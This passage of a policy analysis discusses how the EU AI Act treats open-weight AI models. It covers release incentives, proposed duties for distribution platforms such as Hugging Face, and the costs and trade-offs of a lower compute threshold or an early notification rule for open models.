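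Developers would have to pay for checks, monitoring and infrastructure. *Beyond the Binary* also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. International certification might be the best way to make the levels consistent, but models improve much faster than standards bodies can write formal standards.

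The AI Act currently gives developers below the systemic-risk threshold a reason not to restrict access. A non-EU company that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has two duties. If it gives the weights only to approved researchers, it does not qualify for the open-source exemption and has five. A company that first offers its model as an online service also has five, at least until it publishes the weights. The three extra duties are mostly paperwork, but a company takes them on by choosing the more cautious release.

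CEPS focuses on the period after release, when a foreign developer's representative in Europe cannot control the copies on other people's computers. It therefore proposes legal duties for distribution platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which most people use to find and download models. It also wants the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber capabilities itself, which could shorten the delay before a model is designated.

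Platforms could quickly remove a withdrawn model and block re-uploads. Before publishing a model that requires notification, they could also check whether the developer had notified the Commission. Tse and colleagues likewise see platforms as one of the main places to control access after release.

CEPS acknowledges that files also spread through mirrors and torrents. Someone could also retrain or compress a withdrawn model and upload it under another name, so a platform could not identify every version by comparing files. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. If platforms faced fines for missing a dangerous one, they might remove many harmless models. Platform duties would work best for a short list of withdrawn models and their obvious copies.

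### A lower compute threshold for open models

Lawmakers could also keep the compute presumption but lower the threshold for open-weight models. With a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the downloadable model in the example would be in the upper tier before release. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model and decide whether publishing it was acceptably safe.

The main argument against this is the burden on smaller developers, because much of the cost of evaluation does not depend on how much a company spent on training. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 million, and training uses chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rent for $2 an hour. Training a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million, and the safety programme would add about 7%. Training one with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $4.2 million, and the same programme would add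 24%.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code designed it for a small number of companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Many smaller developers would have no safety team and no experience commissioning outside tests.

The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to write less detailed model reports and simplify their internal oversight, and they can contact the AI Office about support for external evaluations. But they still have to evaluate their models and decide whether the risks are acceptable, which is probably where much of the expense lies.

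The argument's strength depends on the new threshold. Several developers with models near the present one are large companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, that can afford a safety programme. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would therefore burden small developers much less than lowering it to 10^24, which would cover many more models and leave the AI Office to supervise them with the same staff.

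A lower threshold for open-weight models could also discourage open release. A company planning to train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have the systemic-risk duties if it published the weights but not if it kept them private. Some companies would keep them private, even for models that add little danger and would be useful to researchers.

A lower threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would still miss some capable models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is probably below it, because the model would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach it, far more than DeepSeek used for either V4 model. Yet V4.1 Flash scores slightly higher than Qwen3.8 on Artificial Analysis' index. The lower threshold would, however, cover Qwen-2.5 72B, a 2024 model that newer open models have overtaken.

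A narrower change would be to lower the threshold only for notification. Developers could tell the AI Office their estimated compute, early benchmark results and planned release date a month before publishing weights. The office could then test the few models that looked unusually capable, and the Commission could start work on designation before the weights were public. This would burden a small developer much less than the full set of duties. Efficient models below the new threshold would still go unreported unless lawmakers also required notification from developers whose benchmark results came close to those of the best open models.
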